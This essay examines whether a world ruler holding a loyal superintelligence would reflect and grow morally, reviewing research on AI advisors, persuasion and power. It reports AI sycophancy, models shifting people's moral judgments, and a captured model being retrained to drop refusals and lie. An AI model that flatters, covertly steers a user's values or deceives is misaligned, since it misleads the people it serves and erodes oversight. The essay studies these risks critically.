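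The argument fits agents with definite goals better than people. People are often unsure what they want, and they knowingly do things that will change what they want, such as having children or entering a monastery. A ruler who is unsure in this way has fewer definite goals to protect. And if his firmest goal is to do whatever is best, protecting that goal gives him a reason to keep inquiring into what is best.

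A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that people with firm convictions can lose something they think worth fighting for through reflection, in exchange for a fairly arbitrary result. The commenter was replying to the argument that people have nothing to lose by reflecting, because if all good methods of reflection lead to the same values, they should want to reach them, and if the methods don't, no result is better than another. In the commenter's view, that bet makes sense only for people whose values are still unformed. Since the risk grows with the firmness of the convictions, a fanatical ruler would have more reason than most people, by his own standards, to refuse.

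### Rulers who never seriously reflect

The calculation assumes that the ruler considers open reflection at all. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would be interested. They suspect that people today would mostly reject the idea of reflecting on the good *de dicto* (whatever the good turns out to be) as confusing or senseless, expect their views to survive it unchanged, or see their reflective selves as too alien to follow. People don't generally act as if they might be profoundly ignorant about ethics; they like various things, including their own power, and want more of them.

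Some people would want moral advice only within limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention people who would take for granted a particular religion, environmentalism or the overriding importance of biological humans. Politicians already choose advisors who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is wrong.

These are guesses about people, and MacAskill and Moorhouse offer no survey or experiment to support them. People today may neglect reflection partly because they would gain little from it, since they have little time and nobody very good to help them. A ruler would have both the time and the help, but he would also have lifelong habits that nobody could make him change.

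Zach Stein-Perlman raised the same worry about Putin in a comment on *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*. He was somewhat concerned about what Putin would want after ideal reflection, but more concerned that Putin wouldn't reflect well and would do something much dumber with total power. People don't like changing their minds, and they might not listen to an AI that told them something weird or implied that they were bad. Putin might never make himself more intelligent, or even send probes to other stars. Stein-Perlman said he had no strong view on whether this was right.

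Another commenter found it plausible but thought it true of a great many people besides Putin, and credited a similar point to Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about the philosophy of AI. Many people have grown up without an analytical tradition in which reflecting on one's values would make sense. Others, including plenty in Britain, America and Switzerland, aren't interested.

If Stein-Perlman is right, Habryka's argument about Putin's extrapolated volition could be entirely correct and still tell us little about what Putin would do.

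### Is one open inquiry in centuries enough?

Habryka responded to such doubts by saying that millennia are a long time. He found it hard to believe that Putin would cure his diseases but never choose to make himself smarter, or that Putin would work to keep everything the same. The other commenter agreed that Putin might clear the plaque from his brain, but didn't expect this to make him suddenly compassionate.

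Optimists about sole rulers also argue that a ruler with secure power has no reason to lock in his values, because doing so would mean giving up freedom, which is much of what makes power attractive. They expect curiosity, or at least boredom, to outlast any fixed plan. A ruler might ignore philosophy for 300 years and then ask his advisors whether he has been wrong about everything, and on this view asking once may be enough.

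A ruler who lives long enough will very likely start a truly open inquiry into his beliefs, unless he first does something that makes one impossible. If he has a 1 percent chance of starting one each year, and nothing can prevent it, he has a 63 percent chance of starting one within a century and more than a 99 percent chance within 500 years. But if each year he also has a 2 percent chance of making such an inquiry impossible, the inquiry comes first only about a third of the time. Living for a million years wouldn't improve those odds, because one of the two events will almost certainly happen within the first 300. If the yearly chance of closing off inquiry were only 0.1 percent, the inquiry would come first about 91 percent of the time.

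A ruler could unintentionally rule out reflection that might overturn his beliefs. If he sleeps badly because of the people he killed to gain power, he might ask his AI to take away the guilt. Later he might ask it to cure his boredom, or to make him as contented as possible. Each request is understandable but would remove something that might have made him wonder whether he was wrong. One skeptic compares the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and whose mind never matures unless he asks for that too. Habryka's prediction that Putin would make himself smarter is only partly reassuring, because someone can become smarter and less troubled at the same time.

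A ruler could also close off inquiry on purpose, and the optimists' own argument implies that he has a motive. If he will almost certainly reconsider everything within 500 years, and he rates the likely result at 40, he has good reason to prevent that reconsideration now. He could order his AI to disobey any later command that conflicts with his founding principles, or to inspect his opinions every year and reverse any drift. He would lose some freedom, but people with strong convictions often accept that to protect their convictions, as monks do when they take lifelong vows. A ruler who thinks his later self might betray his principles may not feel that he is giving up anything he wants.

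A ruler would probably hesitate even less to bind his successors than to bind himself, since he would be taking away their freedom rather than his own. Even if he kept an open mind all his life, he might leave behind a constitution for AI systems to enforce forever, because he trusted himself more than his heirs. Any open inquiry would then have to happen before he died or handed over power.

Self-binding can also keep inquiry open. A ruler could forbid his AI to alter his mind until he had considered the change for ten years, or order it to keep bringing him critics even after he tired of them. He would be most likely to do this early, while he still had doubts. A ruler who never thought about reflection would have no reason to make such rules.

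### Human values in unfamiliar conditions

Open reflection has its own dangers. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Wei Dai compared human values to machine-learning systems, which tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data. An AI that quickly gave people a great deal of power might put them in situations so new that their moral development couldn't keep up and their moral judgments became essentially random. An AI that searched for whatever a person most wanted might find something that won their approval by exploiting a flaw in their judgment. While sincerely trying to help, it might also produce philosophical arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

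Dai's worries give a cautious ruler a respectable reason to rate the second future in the example at 40. A sensible person may decline to spend a month with a cult even if they can't refute its doctrines in advance, and the ruler could be just as wary of a million years of superhuman argument. Carlsmith wonders whether some ideas would take over anyone who tried to learn everything. He also doubts that a subjectivist could say what was wrong with such an idea once every ideal self had accepted it.

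A ruler who had already ended poverty and disease might reflect with less urgency. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that people often come to care deeply about doing good because something terrible is happening and too few people are trying to stop it. Without such emergencies, working out what to do next might feel more like writing a long-planned novel than like a mission. The commenter left open whether people would reflect better or worse in that state.

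But a ruler can't avoid unfamiliar conditions by refusing to reflect, because ruling the world is an unfamiliar condition. He acquired his values when he had rivals and colleagues and expected to live only a few more decades. If Dai is right about how human values fail, those values may already be leading him to bad judgments, and he would need some kind of reflection to notice.

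## Would AI advisors correct rulers or flatter them?

A ruler whose judgment was going wrong might not notice, so he would depend heavily on his advisors to tell him. Human advisors to autocrats have often kept quiet or lied, because the truth could cost them their jobs or their lives. An AI advisor has no career or family to protect, but its makers may have trained it to please its users.

### What autocrats don't hear

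The economist Ronald Wintrobe argues in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998) that a dictator can make people worship him, but then can't tell whether they mean it. His example is the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he had done. Greek cities that held musical contests sent Nero every prize for it, and some of their delegates begged him to sing after dinner. Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

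A ruler who doesn't know how much people hate him is also in danger. In an interview with NCUSCR, an American organization focused on relations with China, the political scientist Martin Dimitrov explains that the classic writers on the dictator's dilemma thought it had no solution. Rulers who can't tell how unpopular they are repress more, which makes them less secure. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) offers a formal model in which partly competitive elections help because they reveal some of the discontent. But in the model this can lead to more repression, so giving a ruler better information doesn't necessarily make him gentler.

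A Soviet meat campaign shows how bad a ruler's information can get. Nikita Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with America in meat production. In 1958 the region of Ryazan, southeast of Moscow, produced about 48,000 tons of meat for the state. Its Communist Party conference pledged 75,000 for 1959, and the regional leader, Aleksei Larionov, phoned Khrushchev with the news. Three days later one of Khrushchev's most trusted agents arrived and asked, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf, for 150,000. Larionov agreed, and Khrushchev visited in February to say how pleased he was.

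By October the region plainly didn't have enough cattle. Larionov set up a commission that seized livestock from farms and households, and its members phoned district officials before dawn to demand more. When a finance official asked about deception, Larionov threatened to pick him up by his pants and throw him out of the window. In December the region announced it had reached 150,000 tons, but the true figure was 60,000. It had slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed the next year. Larionov killed himself in September 1960. The men who deposed Khrushchev in 1964 held the affair against him.

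*Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) argues that fear alone doesn't explain the fraud. The Kirov region had a similar economy and an equally bullying leader, but its officials cheated much less. Gorlizki attributes the difference to trust. Larionov's circle had worked together for about ten years and would take risks for one another, while Kirov's officials had weaker ties. AI advisors would have no such friendships, but if they were all copies of one model, they might all make the same mistake or hide the same thing. A ruler who wanted to catch errors would do better with advisors that different people had trained separately.

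Today's AI doesn't free autocrats from the dilemma. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that it learns from people who hide their opinions and from officials who adjust the numbers. Its predictions also produce many false alarms when real threats are rare. If one person in 10,000 is a real threat and a system is 99 percent accurate, scanning a million people will catch 99 of the 100 threats but also flag about 10,000 innocent people.

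A ruler with secure power would avoid many of these problems. He would have no rebels to find, and his AI administrators wouldn't need to inflate the meat figures to win promotion. But he would still struggle to learn what frightened subjects thought of him, and if he wanted them to love him, he would have the same problem as Nero.

### Factual errors and moral errors

Khrushchev wanted Soviet workers to eat more meat, a decent aim. An honest advisor with accurate cattle counts could have told him that his plan would leave them with less. Optimists about sole rulers argue that most deaths under dictatorships came from mistakes of this kind, above all in famines, and that a loyal superintelligence would nearly eliminate such mistakes. If they are right about famines, good advice could prevent an enormous amount of suffering without changing anyone's values.

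But accurate information is equally useful to a ruler with a cruel aim. Suppose one ruler takes grain from a province because his officials have exaggerated the harvest, and another takes it to starve the people there. If an advisor correctly predicts a million deaths, the first ruler has a reason to stop, while the second learns that his plan is working.

Many cases fall between these two. A ruler may mistreat his digital servants because he believes they feel nothing, and a superhuman advisor might know whether that is true. The advisor could also tell him that after a century of thought he would be ashamed of what he had done. The advisor could predict this without taking a position on morality, and the prediction would probably have some influence on a ruler who trusted his later self.

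If the ruler knows that his servants suffer and doesn't mind, the advisor can describe their suffering but can't make him care. The critics of Williams's unkind husband have the same problem.

### An advisor that starts from the ruler's own values

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed software that takes a person's own moral principles, gathers the relevant facts and recommends whatever fits those principles best. For example, if someone cares about the environment but doesn't know what a paper cup is made of, the software would tell them which bin to put it in. People who have never formulated any principles could answer questions about particular cases, and the software would work out rules from their answers.

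Giubilini and Savulescu model their AI advisor on Firth's ideal observer. Firth's observer judges what is right for everyone, whereas theirs advises users on what they ought to do given their own principles. It is impartial unless its user instructs it not to be. Catholics and utilitarians, for example, could each have an advisor that applies their own principles.

They also expect the software to change people's values, though only indirectly. A utilitarian might learn from it that his principles require him to give away most of his income. He could then give more than he used to, or decide that utilitarianism demands too much and adopt a milder theory. This is reflective equilibrium, with the software supplying the difficult cases. However, the user decides whether to change his principles or his behavior. A ruler who learned that his professed belief in equality required him to step down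 could resign, or he could reinterpret that belief so that it allowed him to stay in power.

Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that their AI advisor would work equally well for a saint or a psychopath. They propose that a panel of moral experts build in basic filters, such as one that stops the software from ever advising anyone to kill or steal. This could work for ordinary customers, who have to accept the product as sold. A ruler who owned the AI could have the filters removed or appoint the panel.

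Other writers prefer an advisor that questions its user, as Socrates did. Erler and Müller (2025) describe one such proposal in *AI as IA*, where the AI prompts people to think more carefully instead of working out for them what their stated values imply. Critics cited in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* likewise want such systems to encourage reflection and leave the verdict to the user. A Socratic advisor might do a ruler more good, since it would question the principles that the first kind takes for granted. But it would also have more influence over him, because choosing the questions would give it some control over the direction of the conversation. Giubilini and Savulescu themselves suggest that a more advanced version of their software might act as a "persuader".

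### How much can AI change people's minds?

AI can persuade people who are thought to be unpersuadable. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence in a three-round conversation, while a control group discussed something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

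This is some evidence that an advisor could correct a ruler's false beliefs. A fifth is far from a complete conversion, but a ruler could have thousands of such conversations with a much better advisor. He would have to be willing to start them, though, as the participants were.

The same abilities also work for less admirable purposes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and choosing the right instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked especially well. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A ruler who wanted the truth would therefore have reason to worry about an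 advisor trained or instructed to persuade him.

Both of these studies were about conspiracies and politics, where people can at least argue about the facts. Two experiments from 2026 went further and tried to change people's moral judgments. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. In their experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

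Each group moved toward its chatbot's principles. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in attachment to rules and by 0.98 in concern for consequences. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. A difference of 0.53 means the average person who had talked to the rule-based chatbot was more attached to rules than about 70 percent of the other group.

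Lyu and colleagues take this as evidence that people had internalized the principles. But the participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may just have remembered their earlier judgments. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, partly answers this doubt. After discussing the dilemmas, people rated 11 proposed policies, such as compulsory organ donation, that the chatbots hadn't been asked to discuss. The rule-based chatbot made people more attached to rules, and Lyu and colleagues estimate that this made them less likely to vote for each of the policies. The other chatbot made people more concerned with consequences but had no comparable effect on their votes.

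Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then argued for leniency about acts a participant had rated harshly and for strictness about acts they had rated mildly. On a nine-point scale, the mild ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and the harsh ones fell from 7.5 to about 7. Both changes lasted at least two weeks. Ratings of acts people had discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

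The sample is small, and only 26 people contributed to the result for strictness. Participants found both chatbots equally likable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that they didn't notice the manipulation. That is weak evidence, since people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them. But the experiment shows the same people becoming stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, depending on what the chatbot had been told to argue. Their new opinions therefore can't all come from seeing the moral truth more clearly.

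None of the participants in these moral experiments had much at stake. Few people have spent their lives defending a view about nepotism, whereas a ruler may have killed for his beliefs. The experiments show that AI can shift ordinary moral opinions quite easily, but they don't show whether it could persuade a fanatic to give up his beliefs.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is an advisor's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did, including when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical model.

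People who talked to the sycophantic model came away about 25 percent more convinced that they had been right and about 10 percent less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. These effects come from a single conversation and concern what people said they would do. But ordinary people also have friends who may tell them to apologize, and a ruler might have nobody willing to do so.

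Models may be easier to sway about morality than about facts. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models factual and moral questions, then told them that experts or most people preferred a particular answer. On factual questions, models changed a correct answer under misleading pressure 32 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one under helpful pressure 40 percent of the time. On moral questions both figures were 37 percent, so misleading pressure worked as often as helpful pressure.

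The moral result is less striking than it looks because, before any pressure, the models chose the benchmark's answer only 50 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers. If a model's moral answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, pressure toward the benchmark's answer should change them about as often as pressure away from it. The models were also much less capable than those of late 2026. The differences between them are more informative. Under misleading moral pressure, GPT-4o changed its answer 13 percent of the time and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 68 percent. Asking models to reason before answering made them change their answers more often under both kinds of pressure.

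An advisor with this weakness could be accurate about meat production and still tell the ruler that his conduct was fine. He wouldn't even have to press it for that answer, because he would normally tell his own side of the story, and the point of view can affect the verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models' verdicts on everyday disputes were fairly stable when the wording was edited slightly, but changed a great deal when the story was told from another person's point of view.

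### Would a superintelligence flatter anyone who hadn't asked it to?

Optimists about sole rulers accept that current AI is very sycophantic but don't expect this to last. They argue that a system capable of superhuman strategy has to be good at telling truth from fantasy, so it would flatter a ruler only if he asked it to. Ordinary self-deception works because people don't notice themselves doing it, but this ruler would remember telling his AI to soften its criticism. Optimists add that the sort of person who seizes the world would probably consider it weak to ask for flattery.

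The argument is stronger for an advisor that is confused about the truth than for one that knows the truth but has learned that people prefer to hear something else. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model excessively flattering. Users hadn't asked for this, but OpenAI later explained that it had given more weight to their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favored agreeable answers. A more intelligent system trained the same way might be better at working out what each user wanted to hear.

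A ruler could also end up with a flatterer by picking the advisor that seems wisest. Suppose his engineers offer him ten versions. If he is like the people in Cheng's experiments, he will tend to pick one that agrees with him, and he may do the same each time they offer new versions. He could do all this without asking for flattery or doing anything he would be embarrassed to remember.

A ruler might explicitly ask an AI advisor for flattery without realizing it. He could tell the advisor to stop lecturing him, or to remember that he has already considered the objections, and either instruction might be reasonable if the advisor was tiresome. Twenty years later he might remember the instruction as a sensible correction, and his successor might inherit the setting without knowing that anyone had changed it.

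The optimists' argument is strongest for a ruler who wants to know whether he is being flattered. He could ask a second AI advisor that had never learned his preferences to review the first one's answers. Earlier rulers could rarely get an opinion from someone who had nothing to gain or fear from them. But he would still have to believe the review when it was unwelcome.

### Who decides what the advisor says?

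For now, AI companies decide whether AI advisors correct rulers or flatter them. In its January 2026 constitution for general-access Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and not to flatter people or tell even white lies. Anthropic also forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. The company wants AI systems to be able to refuse, just as the soldiers and officials whom past rulers depended on could.

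A ruler advised by such a model would hear unwelcome truths, and might never have become a ruler if he had depended on its help to take power. But Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown, even if the people controlling it have no right to. Claude may decline to help them, but it shouldn't deceive or sabotage them. Anthropic has a good reason to ask this, since Claude's own values could be faulty. But it also means that someone who captured the model and had the necessary skills could train it to stop refusing and to be dishonest.

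In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The document is now based on faithfulness to human intent, within limits that OpenAI sets, and also lists honesty and human agency among its values. These are easily compatible for most users, but a ruler's intentions could conflict with everyone else's agency. An advisor faithful to him would then need a firm limit that didn't come from his instructions. If he controlled OpenAI, he would also set the limits.

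In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the government told federal agencies to stop using its products. One pessimist about sole rulers argues that rulers have always wanted yes-men, and he cites the dispute as evidence that they don't want AI that second-guesses them either.

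The dispute does show that a government may refuse to let a company's AI veto its actions. It shows much less about the advice governments want, because both restrictions concerned the AI's actions rather than its advice. A general may want weapons that always fire when he orders it and intelligence officers who tell him when he is attacking the wrong hill. A ruler could want an AI that carried out every order but first told him frankly what it thought of them. Khrushchev's agents got officials in Ryazan to obey, but he would have been better off if those officials had also been frank.

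Whoever trains the advisor can also bias its advice without the ruler's knowledge. Erler and Müller warn that a company might program a moral advisor to steer customers toward whatever benefits the company. They suggest certifying such systems, as some countries do for financial advice software, and requiring them to justify every recommendation. A company would have a much stronger incentive to bias the advice if its customer ruled the world, because even a small bias could be extremely valuable. Hadshar's fictional executives gained their power in much this way, by supplying the systems that briefed the council.

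### The advisor as author of the ruler's values

An advisor could determine a ruler's values without lying or meaning to manipulate him. One critic of the optimists imagines an AI that tends to point out contradictions and offer to help resolve them, which over the years might turn a ruler into something like a utilitarian. But another AI could tell the same man, correctly, that he would be happier if he studied Confucianism or converted to Christianity. There are far more true and relevant things to say than anyone could listen to, so every advisor has to select, and what it selects depends on its training.

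A simple model shows how much this could matter. Put the ruler's values and the advisor's outlook on a line, and suppose that each year the ruler moves a fraction *r* of the remaining distance toward the advisor. After *t* years, the share of the original gap that is left is

(1 − r)^t

If *r* is 1 percent, 37 percent of the gap remains after a century and less than 1 percent after 500 years. Two rulers with the same advisor would then hold almost the same values, even if they had started at opposite ends of the line. This apparent convergence would not be evidence that they had found the truth, because a different advisor would have brought them together at a different point on the line.

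Flattery changes where the ruler's values end up. Suppose he keeps having the advisor adjusted to suit him, so that each year the advisor's values move 3 percent of the way toward his, while his move 1 percent of the way toward the advisor's. They will converge a quarter of the way from his original values to the advisor's. If only the advisor's values move, the ruler will keep his original values, though he may have better arguments for them.

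The model assumes that people's values move along a line at a fixed rate, which isn't how real people change. The experiments followed people for only weeks or months, and a ruler's temperament might keep pulling him back toward his old views. If that pull were as strong as the advisor's, he would settle halfway between his old views and the ones the advisor encouraged. The model shows only that a weak influence can matter more than a person's starting values if it lasts for centuries and nothing opposes it.

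If a ruler is cruel and his AI advisor's makers are kind, the world would be better off if the advisor moved him toward their values. But the change would have little to do with his own reflection, and the makers would in effect be ruling through him. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be careful about promoting its own views and to help people reason for themselves. This protects a user's independence, but it also leaves a bad ruler freer to keep his bad values.

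A ruler who knows that AI advisors could flatter or capture him might still be swayed. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even though the researchers had warned them about the bias. To protect himself, the ruler could consult several advisors with different outlooks and have each criticize the others. He could also forbid his engineers to reward an advisor for pleasing him or changing his mind, and have them reward it only for being right. This is feasible for factual advice, which can be checked, for example by going to Ryazan and counting the cattle. Nobody has an equally good way to check moral advice, so the engineers would have to decide which advice to reward.

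## Does secure power make people better or worse?

Power might change a ruler's values whatever his advisors told him. Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. In 2026 Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher, and cousin_it, a LessWrong contributor, debated whether this would apply to a ruler with an obedient superintelligence. Both would prefer that nobody build superintelligent AI that obeys particular people. After about ten rounds of private drafts over roughly a month, they published their statements, still disagreeing about how badly things would go if one person had such an AI.

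### Herd's case that secure power "purifies"

Herd makes this argument at greater length in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Herd accepts that power and cruelty have gone together throughout history, but he blames the competition for power. Most monarchs who lost power risked torture and death, often along with their families, and that kind of threat makes people worse. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would be safer than anyone has ever been. Herd therefore thinks that holding such power would be psychologically close to the opposite of holding the kinds of power that historians and psychologists have studied.

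Herd expects such a ruler to behave better almost immediately, because he would have nothing to fear and could make his subjects rich while giving up very little. Herd also thinks character follows circumstances much more than people assume, so someone who finds it easy to be kind for 50 years may become a kinder person. The ruler would also hear other people's ideas and hear himself called a tyrant and a buffoon, and Herd thinks people grow when they face criticism from a position of safety. Finally, Herd thinks most people would rather spend eternity as a great hero than as a great villain if both were equally easy.

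Herd puts the chance of a good to very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent, and the chance of a very bad one at 1 to 10 percent. He counts an outcome as good if the people living in it, and thoughtful people today, would mostly approve of it, which is close to a decent outcome. The two ranges leave almost no probability for a lasting mediocre outcome. Herd finds it hard to believe that anyone would fill the universe with suburbs and never think of anything better. The figures are guesses, and he says he is very uncertain.

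He expects reflection to lead most people close to "libertarian utilitarianism", which values everyone's freedom and wellbeing while keeping a lot of resources for one's own projects. He bases this on human drives and logic rather than moral realism. One commenter thought the prediction far too specific, and the free parameters MacAskill and Moorhouse describe are a reason to agree. But a ruler could leave people free and prosperous without coming close to that philosophy.

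Herd uses "purifies" for two different claims. Sometimes he means that a ruler who feels safe becomes a better person. But when he defines the word, he says only that the ruler's beliefs and values become more coherent, which is very good if they were mostly good and very bad if they weren't. In a reply to a commenter, he even said that he didn't expect anyone's values to change. He argued that the average person has more goodwill than ill will toward others, and that this would be enough given sufficient power and intelligence. On this version, the outcome depends almost entirely on the character of the person who takes power.

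Another commenter called the essay wishful thinking. Herd had argued that powerful people are seldom evil, since they hurt others for profit or sex rather than for the sake of hurting them. The commenter thought that evil people usually do exactly this, and that good people are tempted too but hold back. Herd replied that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism, and that profit stops mattering to someone whose AI can outproduce everybody else.

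Herd's reply works for anything machines can make, but it is weaker if the ruler wants sex or deference from real people, who may not want to give it. His main example is late Russian serfdom, which he says he knows only from asking AI models about it. He concludes that the nobles were mostly greedy rather than sadistic, and that some of the worst abuses came when a noble faced financial ruin. But he also thinks sexual exploitation was probably not rare, and wealth alone would not have ended that. Herd answers that a ruler who isn't a sadist would prefer partners who like him.

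A ruler who is safe from overthrow may also still fear contempt. A third commenter pointed out that plenty of people today are in no physical danger and still worry constantly about what others think of them. Herd agreed that this was a concern, but he thought the easiest way for a ruler to become popular would be to give people what they want, and that a ruler would find forced admiration much less appealing.

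### Leopold II in Belgium and in the Congo

Cousin_it argues that subjects have usually fared worse when their rulers had more power and answered to fewer people. His best example is Leopold II, who reigned over Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch, and his subjects did fairly well. In the Congo his agents took hostages and killed or mutilated people to force villagers to gather rubber. Historians disagree about how many died, but it was probably millions.

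Leopold ruled both Belgium and the Congo, so his temperament can't explain why he treated them differently. Cousin_it attributes the difference to his greater power in the Congo. Herd attributes the atrocities to the rubber trade, and points out that a ruler with AI workers would have no reason to force anyone to gather rubber. Distance and racism surely mattered as well. It is also hard to know how kind Leopold was to the Belgians, since their parliament would have stopped him from treating them as he treated the Congolese.

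Need can't fully explain the forced labor. Leopold's colony nearly ran out of money around 1890, but the rubber boom then made him extremely rich, and the forced labor continued while he spent the profits on palaces and monuments. We would expect this if his wants grew with his means. Herd can still answer that Leopold needed Congolese labor to get his palaces, while a ruler with AI would not need such labor.

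Cousin_it anticipates this answer by pointing out that the early United States had little need for Native Americans' labor and still treated them badly. Herd replies that the settlers wanted their land, which a ruler with access to other planets wouldn't need to take. But cousin_it doubts that a ruler with resources to spare would use them to benefit us. The ruler could design new creatures he liked better, or keep some people and discard the rest. Even a ruler who meant well could impose his ideology on everyone, for example by trying to "cure" gay people.

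A simple model shows why most of history can't settle the argument. Suppose that how badly a ruler treats his subjects is

H = a·T + b·U

where T is how threatened he is and U is how unaccountable he is, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose a mayor scores 2 on both and an absolute king scores 8 on both. If only threat matters, with a = 2 and b = 0, the mayor's harm is 4 and the king's is 16. If only unaccountability matters, with a = 0 and b = 2, the figures are exactly the same. But a ruler with secure power scores 0 on threat and 10 on unaccountability, so the first version predicts no harm and the second predicts 20, more than the king.

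Herd's view requires *a*, the effect of threat on how badly rulers behave, to be large and *b*, the effect of unaccountability, to be small or even negative. Cousin_it's view requires *b* to be large. To test the two views, we need cases where threat and unaccountability don't rise together. Leopold's is one, because the Congolese could do very little to endanger him in Brussels. His abuses in the Congo support cousin_it's view, though the case is an imperfect test because he also profited from rubber.

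### Does comfort breed complacency?

Some commenters doubted that safety leads to moral growth, even if it makes people more pleasant. One argued that such growth usually comes from hard work and painful emotions, which people rarely seek out. Discontented people try entertainment and shopping first, and work on themselves only when those stop distracting them. A superintelligence could keep them distracted indefinitely.

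The same commenter compared the ruler to a three-year-old granted every wish. The commenter thought such a child would probably not grow into even a fairly good version of himself, and that the outcome would depend on his whims. A grown ruler has already learned from parents, teachers and rivals, so he has less growing up left to do. The analogy works better as an objection to Herd's claim that the ruler would keep improving than as a reason to think he would get worse.

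Herd finds it implausible that a ruler would choose a dull future and never replace it with something more interesting. The commenter compared this view to that of a Christian who can't imagine that anyone would live without God forever and never try worshipping him. Someone who doesn't share Herd's taste for an interesting universe may not see it as the natural place to end up.

Some evidence suggests that comfort makes people do less. *The Carnegie Conjecture* (Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen, 1993) found that single Americans who inherited about $150,000 were roughly four times as likely to leave the labor force as those who inherited less than $25,000. This finding concerns only paid work, and some heirs may have quit to do something more worthwhile.

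Hardship can also make people kinder, at least to their neighbors. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), Michal Bauer and colleagues reviewed studies from many countries and found that people who had lived through wartime violence tended to become more cooperative and more involved in their communities. The effect seemed strongest toward members of their own group. This complicates the simple claim that danger makes people worse, although war victims are in a very different position from a king who fears a coup.

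Herd concedes that leaders acquire flatterers, commit further to bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful questions. He expects these habits to matter more early in a reign than in the long run, and hopes an honest AI advisor would counteract them. *On power and its corrupting effects* (2023), a research review, reports that powerful people tend to be overconfident and to discount advice, which makes it less certain that such an advisor would succeed.

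### Experiments on power

Psychologists usually study power by asking some people to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues gave 57 students this exercise and then asked them to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. About 33 percent of those who recalled having power drew it backward to anyone facing them, compared with 12 percent of the others.

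In another of their experiments, 42 students read about a colleague who had a bad meal at a restaurant recommended by a friend. The colleague emailed the friend that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcastic, but the friend didn't know the meal had been bad. Students who had recalled having power were more likely to assume that the friend would detect the sarcasm. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for social psychology.

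Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated the restaurant experiment with 2,969 people as part of Many Labs 3, a project that tested ten psychological effects at about 20 universities and online. The difference shrank to 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. They didn't repeat the forehead experiment, but it had few participants, like the original restaurant experiment. The claim that a feeling of power makes people forget what others know therefore has little support.

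*Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Adam Galinsky, 2010) reports five experiments with Dutch students. In the first, 61 students recalled having or lacking power. Half then rated how wrong it was to overstate travel expenses, and the other half rolled dice in private to decide how many lottery tickets they would get. Students who had recalled having power condemned the cheating more in the first group and claimed more tickets in the second. In the second experiment, students played either a prime minister or a civil servant and rated how acceptable it was to speed when late for an appointment. On a nine-point scale, prime ministers gave an average of 7.6 to their own speeding and 6.3 to other people's, while civil servants gave 7.2 to their own and 7.3 to other people's.

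In the last experiment, 105 students recalled a time when they had power and felt either entitled or not entitled to it. Only those who had felt entitled showed the hypocrisy, while the others judged themselves more harshly than they judged other people. If this is right, a ruler who believed he deserved to rule the world would be more dangerous than one who believed he didn't. *Power shapes power construal* suggests that a ruler would probably come to believe he deserved it. In its three studies, people put in a powerful position tended to see power as a way of serving others, a flattering view that the paper attributes to a sense of entitlement.

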